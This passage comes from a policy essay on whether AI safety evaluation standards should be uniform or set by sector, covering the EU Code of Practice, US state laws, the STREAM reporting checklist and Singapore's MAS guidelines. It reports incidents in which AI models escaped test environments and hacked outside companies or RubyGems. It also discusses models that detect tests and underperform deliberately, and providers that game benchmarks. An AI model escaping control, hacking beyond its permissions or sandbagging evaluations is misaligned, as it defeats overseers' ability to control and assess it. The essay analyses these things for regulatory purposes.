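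Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If medical tasks make up a share w of the score, A's average is 5 − 4w and B's is 1 + 2w, in percent. The two are equal when w is two-thirds. When w is higher, A ranks first, which suits the hospital but misleads the software company. When w is lower, B ranks first, which suits the software company but misleads the hospital.

More generally, one score is enough to compare models only if their ranking is the same in every use. Let f(m, u) be the failure rate of model m in use u, and let a lower score s be better. For any two models m and n, and for every use u, the score must satisfy:

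s(m) < s(n) exactly when f(m, u) < f(n, u)

If two models rank differently for two uses, no single score can match both rankings. If the ranking is the same for every use, any average of the scores that gives each use some weight will reproduce it. Even then, a hospital can use the average only to see which model is better. To decide whether either is safe enough, it needs the figure for medical use.

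Shared risks come close to meeting this condition because their results hardly vary between uses. For other risks, whether models rank the same across uses has to be tested. Earlier research cited by Gringras found that safety scores rise strongly with general ability. If more capable models were safer in every use, their rankings would mostly agree across uses, and a single score would work fairly well.

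A model's result on one safety benchmark may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks for AI agents and found agreement of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), no better than chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) likewise found that three agent benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. It points out that the benchmarks test different behaviours, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. This is a reason not to substitute one for another.

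Some reversals are probably noise. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the model with the lowest overall score, 52.4%, scored 90.9% on misinformation, but there were too few test questions to show that any model was reliably better or worse than the others. Rankings within a single benchmark can be quite stable, however. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 wordings of the instructions given to the AI that grades the answers. The safest and least safe of six models almost always kept their places, and only those in the middle changed order. Differences in the wording of grading instructions are therefore unlikely to explain all the disagreement between benchmarks.

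These studies compare types of dangerous behaviour rather than sectors, so none of them shows directly that the best model for a hospital differs from the best one for a bank. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) does find a reversal within medicine. Clinical experts compared models' answers, and the model they preferred most often failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of cases, against 7.2% for a more cautious model. Failures were also concentrated in particular specialties. A hospital could therefore choose badly even with a score based entirely on medical questions, if the score measured which answers doctors like or averaged over specialties the hospital doesn't have.

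## Uniform standards for general-purpose models

The case for a uniform standard has four premises: some severe risks are the same in every sector, a provider can't foresee every use, only the provider has enough access to test a model deeply, and shared tests let people compare models. Each premise is at least partly true, but none supports a fully uniform standard.

### The premises and their weak points

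Some severe risks do not depend on the sector. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whether its customers are hospitals or banks. A model that breaks out of its developer's test environment may not have any customers yet. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. It had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as allowed in the test. Anthropic and OpenAI reported similar incidents. A standard for hospitals or banks would not have covered these incidents.

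But this argument supports only a short list of uniform tests. Someone who accepts uniform tests for weapons risks and for models escaping control can still want health authorities to write the test for hospital discharge notes. Each test added to the list needs its own evidence that the risk it measures hardly changes between uses.

**A provider cannot foresee every use.** A school might use the software company's coding tool to mark homework, which no regulator had in mind when writing a list for software. Tests of the model's general abilities would give at least some warning, but a provider can't design a good test for a use it can't foresee. The school knows what it wants from the tool and can check the marks against a teacher's. Unforeseen uses are therefore a reason to test for general dangers before release and to have someone other than the provider test for the particular ones.

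Only a model's provider can test it deeply, because a deployer such as a hospital usually has much less access. The provider has the weights and the training data, and often a version of the model with few safeguards, which it can test to learn what an attacker could achieve by bypassing those safeguards. It may also be able to read the model's chain of thought, the working that the model writes out before it answers.

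The provider also has a financial interest in the result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Merck had better access to the evidence than anyone else, but that didn't protect patients. A provider can also give outsiders the access it has, so it need not be the only one to run deep tests.

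**Shared tests allow comparison.** If two providers run the same test in the same way, a bank can compare their scores, and a government can see whether this year's models are more dangerous than last year's. Comparability is the premise most often overstated. Providers can test for the same risk with different questions, tools and pass marks, which makes their results not comparable. If the tests are identical, providers know what to expect and can prepare for them.

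### The EU Code of Practice as a materiality rule

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to meet these duties. Its 40-page safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) works as a materiality rule because it determines which risks a provider has to assess and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

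Every signatory must assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model helps to cause an attack or accident, for example by making a weapon easier to obtain.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of many people, or of a few people who make high-stakes decisions.

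A signatory can't drop any of these four by declaring it immaterial. SASB's lists are predictions that a company may depart from, but these four are closer to the bright-line rules that the U.S. Supreme Court refused to adopt.

For all other risks, the provider uses its own judgement within a set process. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on examples including major accidents, discrimination, damage to public mental health and concentration of power. It must also consider past incidents and near misses. It then decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

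A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on the model. Other features, such as speed and irreversibility, also help determine whether a risk is systemic.

The condition about advanced capabilities probably excludes most of what the hospital and the bank want to know. Older models also invent doses and treat loan applicants unequally, so these problems are not obviously specific to the newest models. A provider that would rather not test for them therefore has a reasonable argument for leaving them out. A provider could argue the opposite if the same error might spread through thousands of hospitals, and the Code does name false output and discriminatory bias as possible sources of systemic risk. Providers must describe their selection process to the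 AI Office, but the Code doesn't explicitly require a reason for each risk they leave out. GRI does require one for each topic in its sector standards that an organization leaves out.

The provider must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case its tests were too weak or its safeguards fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has fixed the problem.

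Samwald and colleagues let each provider set the level of each tier. One provider could set its biological threshold at a model that can guide a complete beginner, and another at a model that gives useful help to a trained biologist. Both would be assessing the same risk, but "below our threshold" would mean something different in each report.

The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. It contains:

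- how the provider made the model and expects people to use it;
- why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail;
- the results of all relevant tests and how testers ran them;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- any available reports from the outside evaluators who took part.

The random samples are a sensible precaution, since a provider that chose its own examples could pick flattering ones. Signatories must update the report when something has "materially undermined" their reasons for accepting the risk. For their most capable models, they must normally update it at least every six months.

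The AI Office receives this report almost unredacted, while the public gets only a summary, and only as far as publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. So a hospital choosing between two models can't count on seeing the results. The report's contents are also selected for a regulator deciding whether a model may stay on the market, and a hospital needs different information to decide which model to buy.

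### How deployment comes back in

The chapter covers models, not the systems that developers build around them. But under its principle of contextual assessment, a provider should consider what software others may integrate the model into and how much computing power may be available when it is used, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee this.

Samwald and colleagues require the provider to test the model under conditions that match how it expects people to use the model, including similar tools and surrounding software. The tests must also match the skill of the attackers the provider is worried about. If the provider plans to sell a coding tool that can run programs, testing the model's cyberattack ability only in a chat window would not be enough. After release, the provider must monitor the model inside its own products and update the Model Report if the way people use the model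 changes materially.

The Code sets uniform compulsory topics but not uniform test conditions. This is a reasonable compromise for risks such as cyberattacks, where tools make a large difference, but it helps less with ordinary errors. The provider has to consider only uses it plans, knows about or can foresee, and a small firm may have built the hospital's note-drafting product without telling anyone. The provider also has to consider context only for systemic risks, so this chapter doesn't require it to find out how carefully tired doctors read the notes. Separate EU rules cover high-risk uses such as lending.

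### Legal status and enforcement

Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a provider has complied with the AI Act. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers can also refuse to sign it and comply another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that it can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. According to Soares, the requests covered protection against security threats, access for independent testers, and monitoring after release. *EU droht KI-Anbietern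 mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson called the Act "fully enforced" in September and said that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

The AI Office has strong powers but few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement started. Under a uniform standard, the same readers receive every provider's report, and 36 people can't repeat many of the tests. Soares also reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not reported an incident in May, in which its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Code normally gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

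By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. The Commission holds that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, which makes it uncertain whether it can be used against unreleased models.

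The Code's wording supports the Commission's position here, because signatories also commit to assessing risks during development. But the full Model Report is due only around release. The EU's uniform standard is therefore legally weakest before release, when the incidents that best support such a standard occurred.

### California and New York

Two American states have passed narrower laws, both aimed at developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and their reports must summarise their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took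 part.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few causes, such as expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The risk that a model would wrongly refuse loans to thousands of people would not meet this definition. *Basic v. Levinson* similarly weighs probability and magnitude, but SB 53 sets a minimum magnitude.

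New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law closely, and the amended act treats large developers in much the same way. The main practical difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days, or 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. The amendments also removed the original bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

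Both states require developers to describe their own tests but don't specify which tests to run, so their rules are mainly reporting standards. The EU's Code is also partly an evaluation standard, because it sets conditions for how rigorous the tests must be. None of the three gives providers a common set of questions and a common pass mark.

### Why the same topic gives different results

Suppose a model can correctly answer 40% of a set of difficult biology questions. The invented figures below show what different providers could report for it.

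| How the provider runs the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice with four options, one try | 55% |
| Open-ended answers, one try | 40% |
| Open-ended answers with web search, one try | 60% |
| Open-ended answers with web search, counted as correct if any of ten tries succeeds | 85% |

The model scores 55% on multiple choice because it correctly guesses a quarter of the 60% of questions it can't otherwise answer. The other differences in score come from tools and effort. A provider with a 50% warning level would issue a warning in three of the four cases, while a provider with an 80% level would do so only in the last. Readers would therefore learn very little from a result reported only as "biology test, below threshold."

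Providers do change tests in this way. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory procedures, in which OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well be an improvement, but it means OpenAI's score can't be compared with scores on the original version. Gringras's experiments suggest that question format can have a large effect on scores.

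Testing effort matters most when a low score is the desirable result. Getting the best performance out of a model, which testers call elicitation, takes time, computing power and skill at writing instructions. A provider that rushes its tests for weapons knowledge may find little and report the model as safe without intending to mislead anyone. Outsiders can't tell from the low score whether the model lacks the ability or the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit it.

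STREAM is an attempt to make such differences visible. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and limited the first version to chemical and biological benchmarks. Their checklist has six parts:

- Threat relevance: which danger the test concerns, and what result would establish or rule out a dangerous ability.
- Construction and scoring: the number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers.
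- Elicitation: the exact version tested, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get the best performance.
- Performance: typical scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
- Baseline: how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison was not feasible.
- Interpretation: what the provider concluded, what evidence would prove it wrong, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

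The human baseline is easy to overlook. A model reported to score "above human average" may have been compared with undergraduates or with specialists in the relevant kind of virus, and these would be very different findings.

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the provider show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. This is better than disclosing nothing, though readers then have to trust that body.

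STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not of the tests themselves. A provider could run a weak test, describe it perfectly and score well on the checklist, though an expert reading the report could see that the test was weak. Abraham and Bucknall's audit suggests that some published reports fall short even on simple items, such as naming the exact version tested.

### Gaming a shared test

Gaming is common in sustainability reporting, but AI providers have additional methods because they can change the product to suit the test. The simplest is to train the model for the test. Public test questions can end up in the training data by accident, and the model then reproduces answers it couldn't have worked out. A provider can also train a model to refuse the specific dangerous questions in a safety test. This improves the score, but someone who rephrases a question may still get an answer.

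A provider can raise its score by testing many variants of a model and reporting only the best result, even if nobody cheats on any single run. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that some providers had done this with private versions of their models. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The website's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

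A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Imagine 27 variants that are all equally good and would each get 60% of questions right in the long run. On a test with n questions, the standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

If a model's true score is 60%, the standard error on a 200-question test is about 3.5 percentage points. The best of 27 independent results will on average be about two standard errors too high, so a provider that publishes only its best result can expect to report 67%. If the test measures a dangerous ability, the provider can publish the lowest result instead, which will on average be about 53%. The difference between the two figures comes entirely from chance and selection.

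McCaslin and colleagues note that the evidence for this practice comes from tests of general ability, and they expect only that the practice might spread to safety tests. Under the EU's Code, a provider can skip outside evaluation for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, and part of the proof is that the model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks. A provider that wanted the exemption would therefore have a reason not to try too hard to get higher scores.

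A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The closest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a model might do it without anyone at the provider intending or noticing it. The Code's rules on elicitation therefore require testers to use methods that make a model less likely to underperform deliberately.

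### Secret questions, outside evaluators and repeated trials

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train towards them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. The questions can also stop being secret, because a provider that hosts the model can record them when someone runs the test. Samwald and colleagues address this by forbidding signatories to train on outside evaluators' questions, or on the model's answers to them, without the evaluators' permission.

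*Humanity's First Exam* is a test of easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) released about 20% of the questions, enough for readers to judge what the test is like, and kept the rest secret. But Kelly and colleagues work at Google, whose models are in the ranking, so the remaining questions are hidden from rival providers but not from Google. If regulators relied on such a test, an independent body would be a better keeper of it.

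Outside evaluators also help limit selective reporting. Under the Code, they must be financially independent of the provider and have access comparable to that of its own testers. After release, some of them must be able to test the version with the fewest safeguards, and the provider can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These fairly demanding requirements answer much of the objection that only the provider can test deeply. One loophole lets a provider go without outside evaluators before release if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

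Repeating a test reduces the role of luck and can reveal problems that an average hides. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

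Small error rates would produce most of this drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it is right four times in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. A discharge note that depended on ten such answers would be free of errors only 74% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how reliable models are on easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, so a bank whose model reads scanned payslips should probably worry more about this result than a hospital whose notes are all text.

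Repeated trials still leave a choice about what to count. If a model succeeds on each try with probability p, and the tries are independent, then in k tries:

- the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ;
- the chance that it succeeds every time is pᵏ.

For a weapons test, the chance of at least one success is usually the more relevant figure, provided an attacker can tell a good answer from a bad one. A model that gives useful help 20% of the time has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten tries. A patient receives only one discharge note, so the hospital needs to know how often the model gets everything right. If a provider published only a single-try average, the figure would be too low for the government's purposes and too high for the hospital's.

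## Standards set by the sector of deployment

The case for sector-specific standards has three premises: most harm depends on how people use a model, sectors already have their own regulators and limits, and irrelevant tests hide the relevant ones. A health authority that wrote its own standard could require the figure that hospitals need, such as the share of discharge notes with no errors.

### The premises and their objections

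Harm depends on how a system is used in the case of wrong drug doses and biased loan advice, but much less in the case of help with weapons. A sector is only a rough stand-in for a use. A bank's AI loan adviser and the chatbot that helps its staff reset their passwords share few risks, while the bank's programmers may use the same coding tool as a software company. A standard for banking therefore has to be divided by use, and there are too many uses to write a separate standard for each.

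Sectors have their own thresholds and regulators. Doctors are better placed than AI engineers to judge how many wrong doses a hospital may tolerate. Bank supervisors can recognise an unexplained loan refusal and demand the bank's files. But a sector regulator's powers usually cover only the firms it supervises. It can tell a hospital to test a model, but it often can't make the model's provider hand over the training data.

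This lack of access matters less for measuring harm than for explaining it. A hospital doesn't need to see the model's weights to compare a thousand notes with the patient records. If too many notes omit a medicine, the hospital may not be able to find out why, but it can add a check or change supplier.

Tests that are irrelevant to a sector can obscure the relevant ones when results are averaged. Suppose a provider publishes the average failure rate over 40 equally weighted tests, one of which counts omitted medicines. If the failure rate on that test rises from 1% to 9%, the average rises by only 0.2 percentage points, which a hospital would hardly notice. Publishing the 40 results separately would solve most of this problem without removing any tests, so the problem is a better argument for sector-specific reports than for sector-specific testing.

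Some uses also cross sectors. A health insurer might have the model read discharge notes and recommend whether to pay a claim. The health authority would worry about misread notes and the insurance supervisor about unfair refusals, and each might assume the other was checking. Someone who asks a general chatbot about chest pain and then about a mortgage may not be dealing with a supervised hospital or bank.

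### What medical evaluations add

Medicine has some of the best evidence on whether sector tests reveal more than general ones. Bedi and colleagues (2025) developed *MedHELM* after observing that models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, which measure little of daily clinical work. They worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 tasks in five categories, then assembled 35 benchmarks to cover them and tested nine leading models. The table shows the range in which most models scored, on a scale from 0 to 1.

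| Category of work | Score |
|---|---|
| Writing clinical notes | 0.73–0.85 |
| Communicating with patients | 0.78–0.83 |
| Helping with medical research | 0.65–0.75 |
| Supporting clinical decisions | 0.56–0.72 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

A hospital relying on exam scores would have expected good results in every category. The models scored lowest in administration, which seems like the safest place to start using AI. The categories contain different kinds of test, so a difference of a few hundredths between their scores means little. The models are also old by late 2026, and their successors would probably do better.

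Even a medical benchmark can miss what happens when patients use a model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models or to join a control group, whose members could use whatever source they normally would.

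On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Neither benchmarks of medical knowledge nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

The study is strong evidence that harm depends on use, because it was a randomised experiment that tested the same models with and without participants. The result suggests that a list of medical questions is not enough, and a standard for this use would need tests with real people. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) were well behind the best by 2026, and newer ones may be better at getting the right details from a worried user.

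### Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). MAS expects institutions to make clear who is accountable for AI risks and to manage those risks from a system's development to its retirement, including when the AI comes from a third party. MAS expects these measures to be proportionate to the risk.

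Institutions can phase in the MAS guidelines. The two sections on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and institutions have until 7 October 2028 to meet two more, on controls over the AI life cycle and the skills and resources an institution needs. The dates are from Tan (2026), *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*, and the section topics are from Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

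Institutions grade the materiality of each use of AI, and the grade determines how closely they control that use. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reviewed how banks do this in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024).

MAS's November 2025 consultation draft proposed three dimensions for the grade. Impact is the damage a failure could do to customers or the institution. Complexity is how new the technology is and how hard it is to understand. Reliance is how much the institution depends on the AI and how freely the AI can act. According to *Singapore*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Baker McKenzie, institutions would have to consider at least these three dimensions and rate the risk both before and after their controls. Xinhua's report on the final guidelines mentions proportionality but not the three dimensions, so it is safest to treat them as features of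 the draft.

Under the draft, a higher grade meant stricter controls, according to an MAS statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). High-risk AI would need validation by people independent of its developers, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*. An institution whose AI risks were material overall would also need a dedicated committee drawn from several departments. The institution's size and nature mattered too (Genesan, *Consultation*, 2026), so a small fund manager would have less to do than a large bank.

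Under the final guidelines, institutions are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, including AI that others develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank therefore can't answer a complaint about a refused loan by blaming the model's developer. Under the draft, institutions were also expected to run their own tests where a supplier disclosed too little.

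### Two uses of one model

Suppose a bank uses the same model to advise loan officers and to answer employees' questions about passwords and printers. The bank scores each dimension from 1 to 3 and adds up the scores, treating a total of 7 or more as high risk and 5 or 6 as medium. The scoring method and the scores are invented.

| Dimension | Loan adviser | Staff helpdesk |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 3: a wrong refusal can cost someone a home | 1: an employee loses a few minutes |
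| Complexity | 3: a large general-purpose model | 3: the same model |
| Reliance | 2: an officer decides, but usually follows the advice | 1: an employee can phone a technician |
| Total | 8 (high) | 5 (medium) |

The loan adviser would need independent validation before the bank could use it. The validators might test for bias with paired applications and check how often officers overrule the advice. The provider's test results are the same for both uses, so the difference in how the bank treats them comes entirely from what it knows about its own business.

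The helpdesk gets a medium grade only because its model is complex. The bank may also have a simple old formula for screening credit card applications. With 2 for impact, 1 for complexity and 3 for reliance, the formula scores 6, which puts it in the same class as the helpdesk even though it refuses some applications without anyone looking at them. If the bank ignored complexity, the formula would score 5 out of 6 and the helpdesk 2.

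The second rating, after controls, could also be wrong if the bank counts the same safeguard twice. The bank has already given the loan adviser a lower score for reliance because an officer makes the decision, so counting the officer's review as a control would credit that safeguard again.

### Industry's objections

ASIFMA, a trade association with about 150 members in Asian finance, made complexity one of its main complaints (ASIFMA, 2026). Most of its members thought complexity was a poor guide to harm and would become a worse one as technology changed. They particularly disliked treating every AI agent as complex. ASIFMA wanted impact and reliance to determine the grade, with complexity only adjusting it.

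That seems right for the helpdesk, but complexity still deserves some weight. The bank can list every way a short formula might go wrong, but its estimate of a large model's impact is uncertain, and the grade should reflect that uncertainty somehow.

ASIFMA also objected to keeping a full inventory of AI uses, partly because it was unclear whether several agents running on one system would need separate entries. It proposed full records for higher-risk uses and a few basic details for the rest. This is a sensible compromise as long as every use gets at least a short entry, because a bank can't grade a use it hasn't listed.

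The hardest disagreement concerned suppliers. A bank's law firm or payroll company may use AI without the bank knowing. ASIFMA wanted to limit the guidelines to AI that the institution itself buys, and argued that providers should remain accountable for whatever they control. It complained that suppliers often change their AI products without notice, which is consistent with Abraham and Bucknall's findings about model versions. But MAS supervises the bank and generally not the company that made the model, so excusing the bank might have left MAS with nobody to hold accountable.

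The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents fund managers, doubted that separate AI guidelines were needed. Fund managers must already give investors accurate information and protect their systems, whatever technology they use. The institute feared that detailed rules for AI would discourage useful experiments, and asked MAS to wait for the international body of securities regulators to finish its work. If MAS went ahead, the institute wanted fund managers to have flexibility in how they assess materiality.

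Existing rules cover most of the outcomes that MAS cares about, but they don't necessarily require a firm to find out where it uses AI. A firm that doesn't know this can hardly check whether it is complying with the rules.

MAS went ahead, but gave institutions two years for the life-cycle controls instead of the 12-month transition it had proposed. ASIFMA had asked it to consider a longer or phased transition, and had also complained that the draft still reflected older kinds of machine learning. According to Tan, MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for AI agents.

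### How the EU sorts systems by purpose

Singapore lets each institution grade the risk of its own AI uses. The EU's AI Act instead lists high-risk uses, which leaves less to judgment. Its rules for these uses are separate from those for general-purpose models, which the Code of Practice covers. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so there is no record of how well they work.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first applies if the system is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. These laws cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

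The second is through a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, policing and essential services. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, but that entry explicitly excludes detecting financial fraud. A bank could therefore use one model for both tasks on the same loan application, and only the credit assessment would be high-risk.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The bank's loan adviser is high-risk. A tool that only tidies the wording of a doctor's discharge note probably isn't, but software that recommends a dose would normally count as a medical device and need an outside check. A general coding tool isn't on the list of high-risk uses, even if it can delete a company's files.

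The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk according to their purpose, but its main requirements are the same for all high-risk systems. The provider of a loan adviser and the provider of an exam-marking tool must both manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act leaves the question of what is appropriate for loans or exams to technical standards and providers.

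### The dispute over product sectors

The AI Act originally had two lists of product laws. Makers of products covered by the first list, which included machinery and medical devices, had to follow the Act's high-risk requirements as well as their own product law. These requirements do not apply directly to products covered by the second list, which includes cars and aircraft, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new rules under the sector's own law.

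In 2026 the European Parliament wanted to move every law on the first list to this sectoral treatment, but the final text moved only machinery. Medical devices stayed under both regimes, and the Commission gained the power to limit overlaps between them.

Manufacturers argued that they would have to prove the same thing twice. A company that makes software for reading scans already has to manage risks, show clinical evidence and monitor the product after sale. The AI Act would add new definitions and paperwork, and there were already too few bodies qualified to check devices. Delays could keep good products from patients. But the Act already let manufacturers combine the two sets of documents and tests. This weakens their argument because it reduces the duplication, although it doesn't remove the cost of any additional requirements.

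Certifiers, the companies that check products before sale, warned that treating AI sector by sector would split one set of rules into many. A company whose camera software went into lifts, toys and factory machines could face three sets of requirements on three timetables. Certifiers had an interest in keeping the checks because they earn money from them, but their point about the camera software is fair. It is a version of the objection that uses of AI cross sector boundaries.

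Civil society groups saw the proposal as deregulation presented as simplification. They were more concerned that product laws mainly protect people from physical harm, while the AI Act also covers discrimination and other violations of fundamental rights. Moving a product to sector law could also leave a gap until the Commission wrote the new sector rules.

There is a reasonable case for treating machinery and medical devices differently. The EU's machinery law, adopted in 2023, already has provisions on safety components that learn. Its medical device law dates from 2017, before general-purpose models were in wide use, and has no comparable section on AI. Whether a sector's own law is enough depends on what it contains, so a single answer for every product law would be wrong for some of them. Political bargaining may have mattered more than this reasoning, however.

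The hospital's supplier now has to follow two laws if its software recommends doses. How much work this adds will depend largely on how the Commission uses its new power.

### Choosing a favourable category

When a company's duties depend on the category of use, it has a reason to choose a category that favours it, much as companies can gain from a favourable industry classification in sustainability reporting.

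The easiest way for a provider to avoid a sector's standards is a disclaimer. A provider can prohibit the use of its product for credit decisions in its terms, and then sell it to banks. The AI Act limits this by defining the intended purpose from sales material and statements as well as from the instructions and technical documents, so a provider that advertises to loan officers can't easily rely on the disclaimer.

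American regulators have dealt with a similar problem in laboratory tests. Some manufacturers labelled tests "for research use only", which exempted them from most of the rules for medical tests, but laboratories used them on patients. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration said in 2013 guidance that it would look at how a company marketed and distributed a test, whatever the label.

A bank that ignores a provider's honest disclaimer takes on the provider's duties for the high-risk system. This discourages banks from repurposing a cheap general tool. The Act normally requires the original provider to help with information and technical access, but not if the provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Cautious providers of general-purpose products therefore have good reason to include a disclaimer, which can leave the duties with the party that knows least about the model.

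**Self-assessed exemptions.** A system with a listed sensitive use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to finished human work, checks for departures from earlier decisions, and preparatory work. A provider could describe almost any system that advises a person as preparatory, since the person makes the final decision.

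Under the law, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling includes evaluating people's finances automatically, so the loan adviser can't use the exemption. Other providers that claim it must write down their reasons before they sell the product and show them to the authorities on request. The authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

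Honest misclassifications will be hard to tell from deliberate ones. When appliedAI (2023), a German AI initiative, classified 106 business uses of AI under a draft of the EU AI Act, it found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were not, and 40% were unclear. The final Act is clearer in some places, but a provider with an unclear case will naturally prefer the classification that costs less to comply with.

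Singapore's approach has a similar weakness, because a bank saves itself work by giving a use a low grade. The draft exempted some uses, such as summarising research papers, from most requirements, and ASIFMA complained that the reasons for these exemptions were unclear. When a loan officer asks a model to summarise an applicant's file, the task looks very similar to summarising a research paper. A supervisor can inspect the grades, but it has to know the bank well to see which ones are too low.

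A company can also split a product into separate tools. The loan adviser could become one tool that reads payslips, another that estimates monthly spending and a third that ranks the applications on the officer's screen with the weakest at the bottom. Each tool looks like preparation, but together they amount to advice on whom to refuse.

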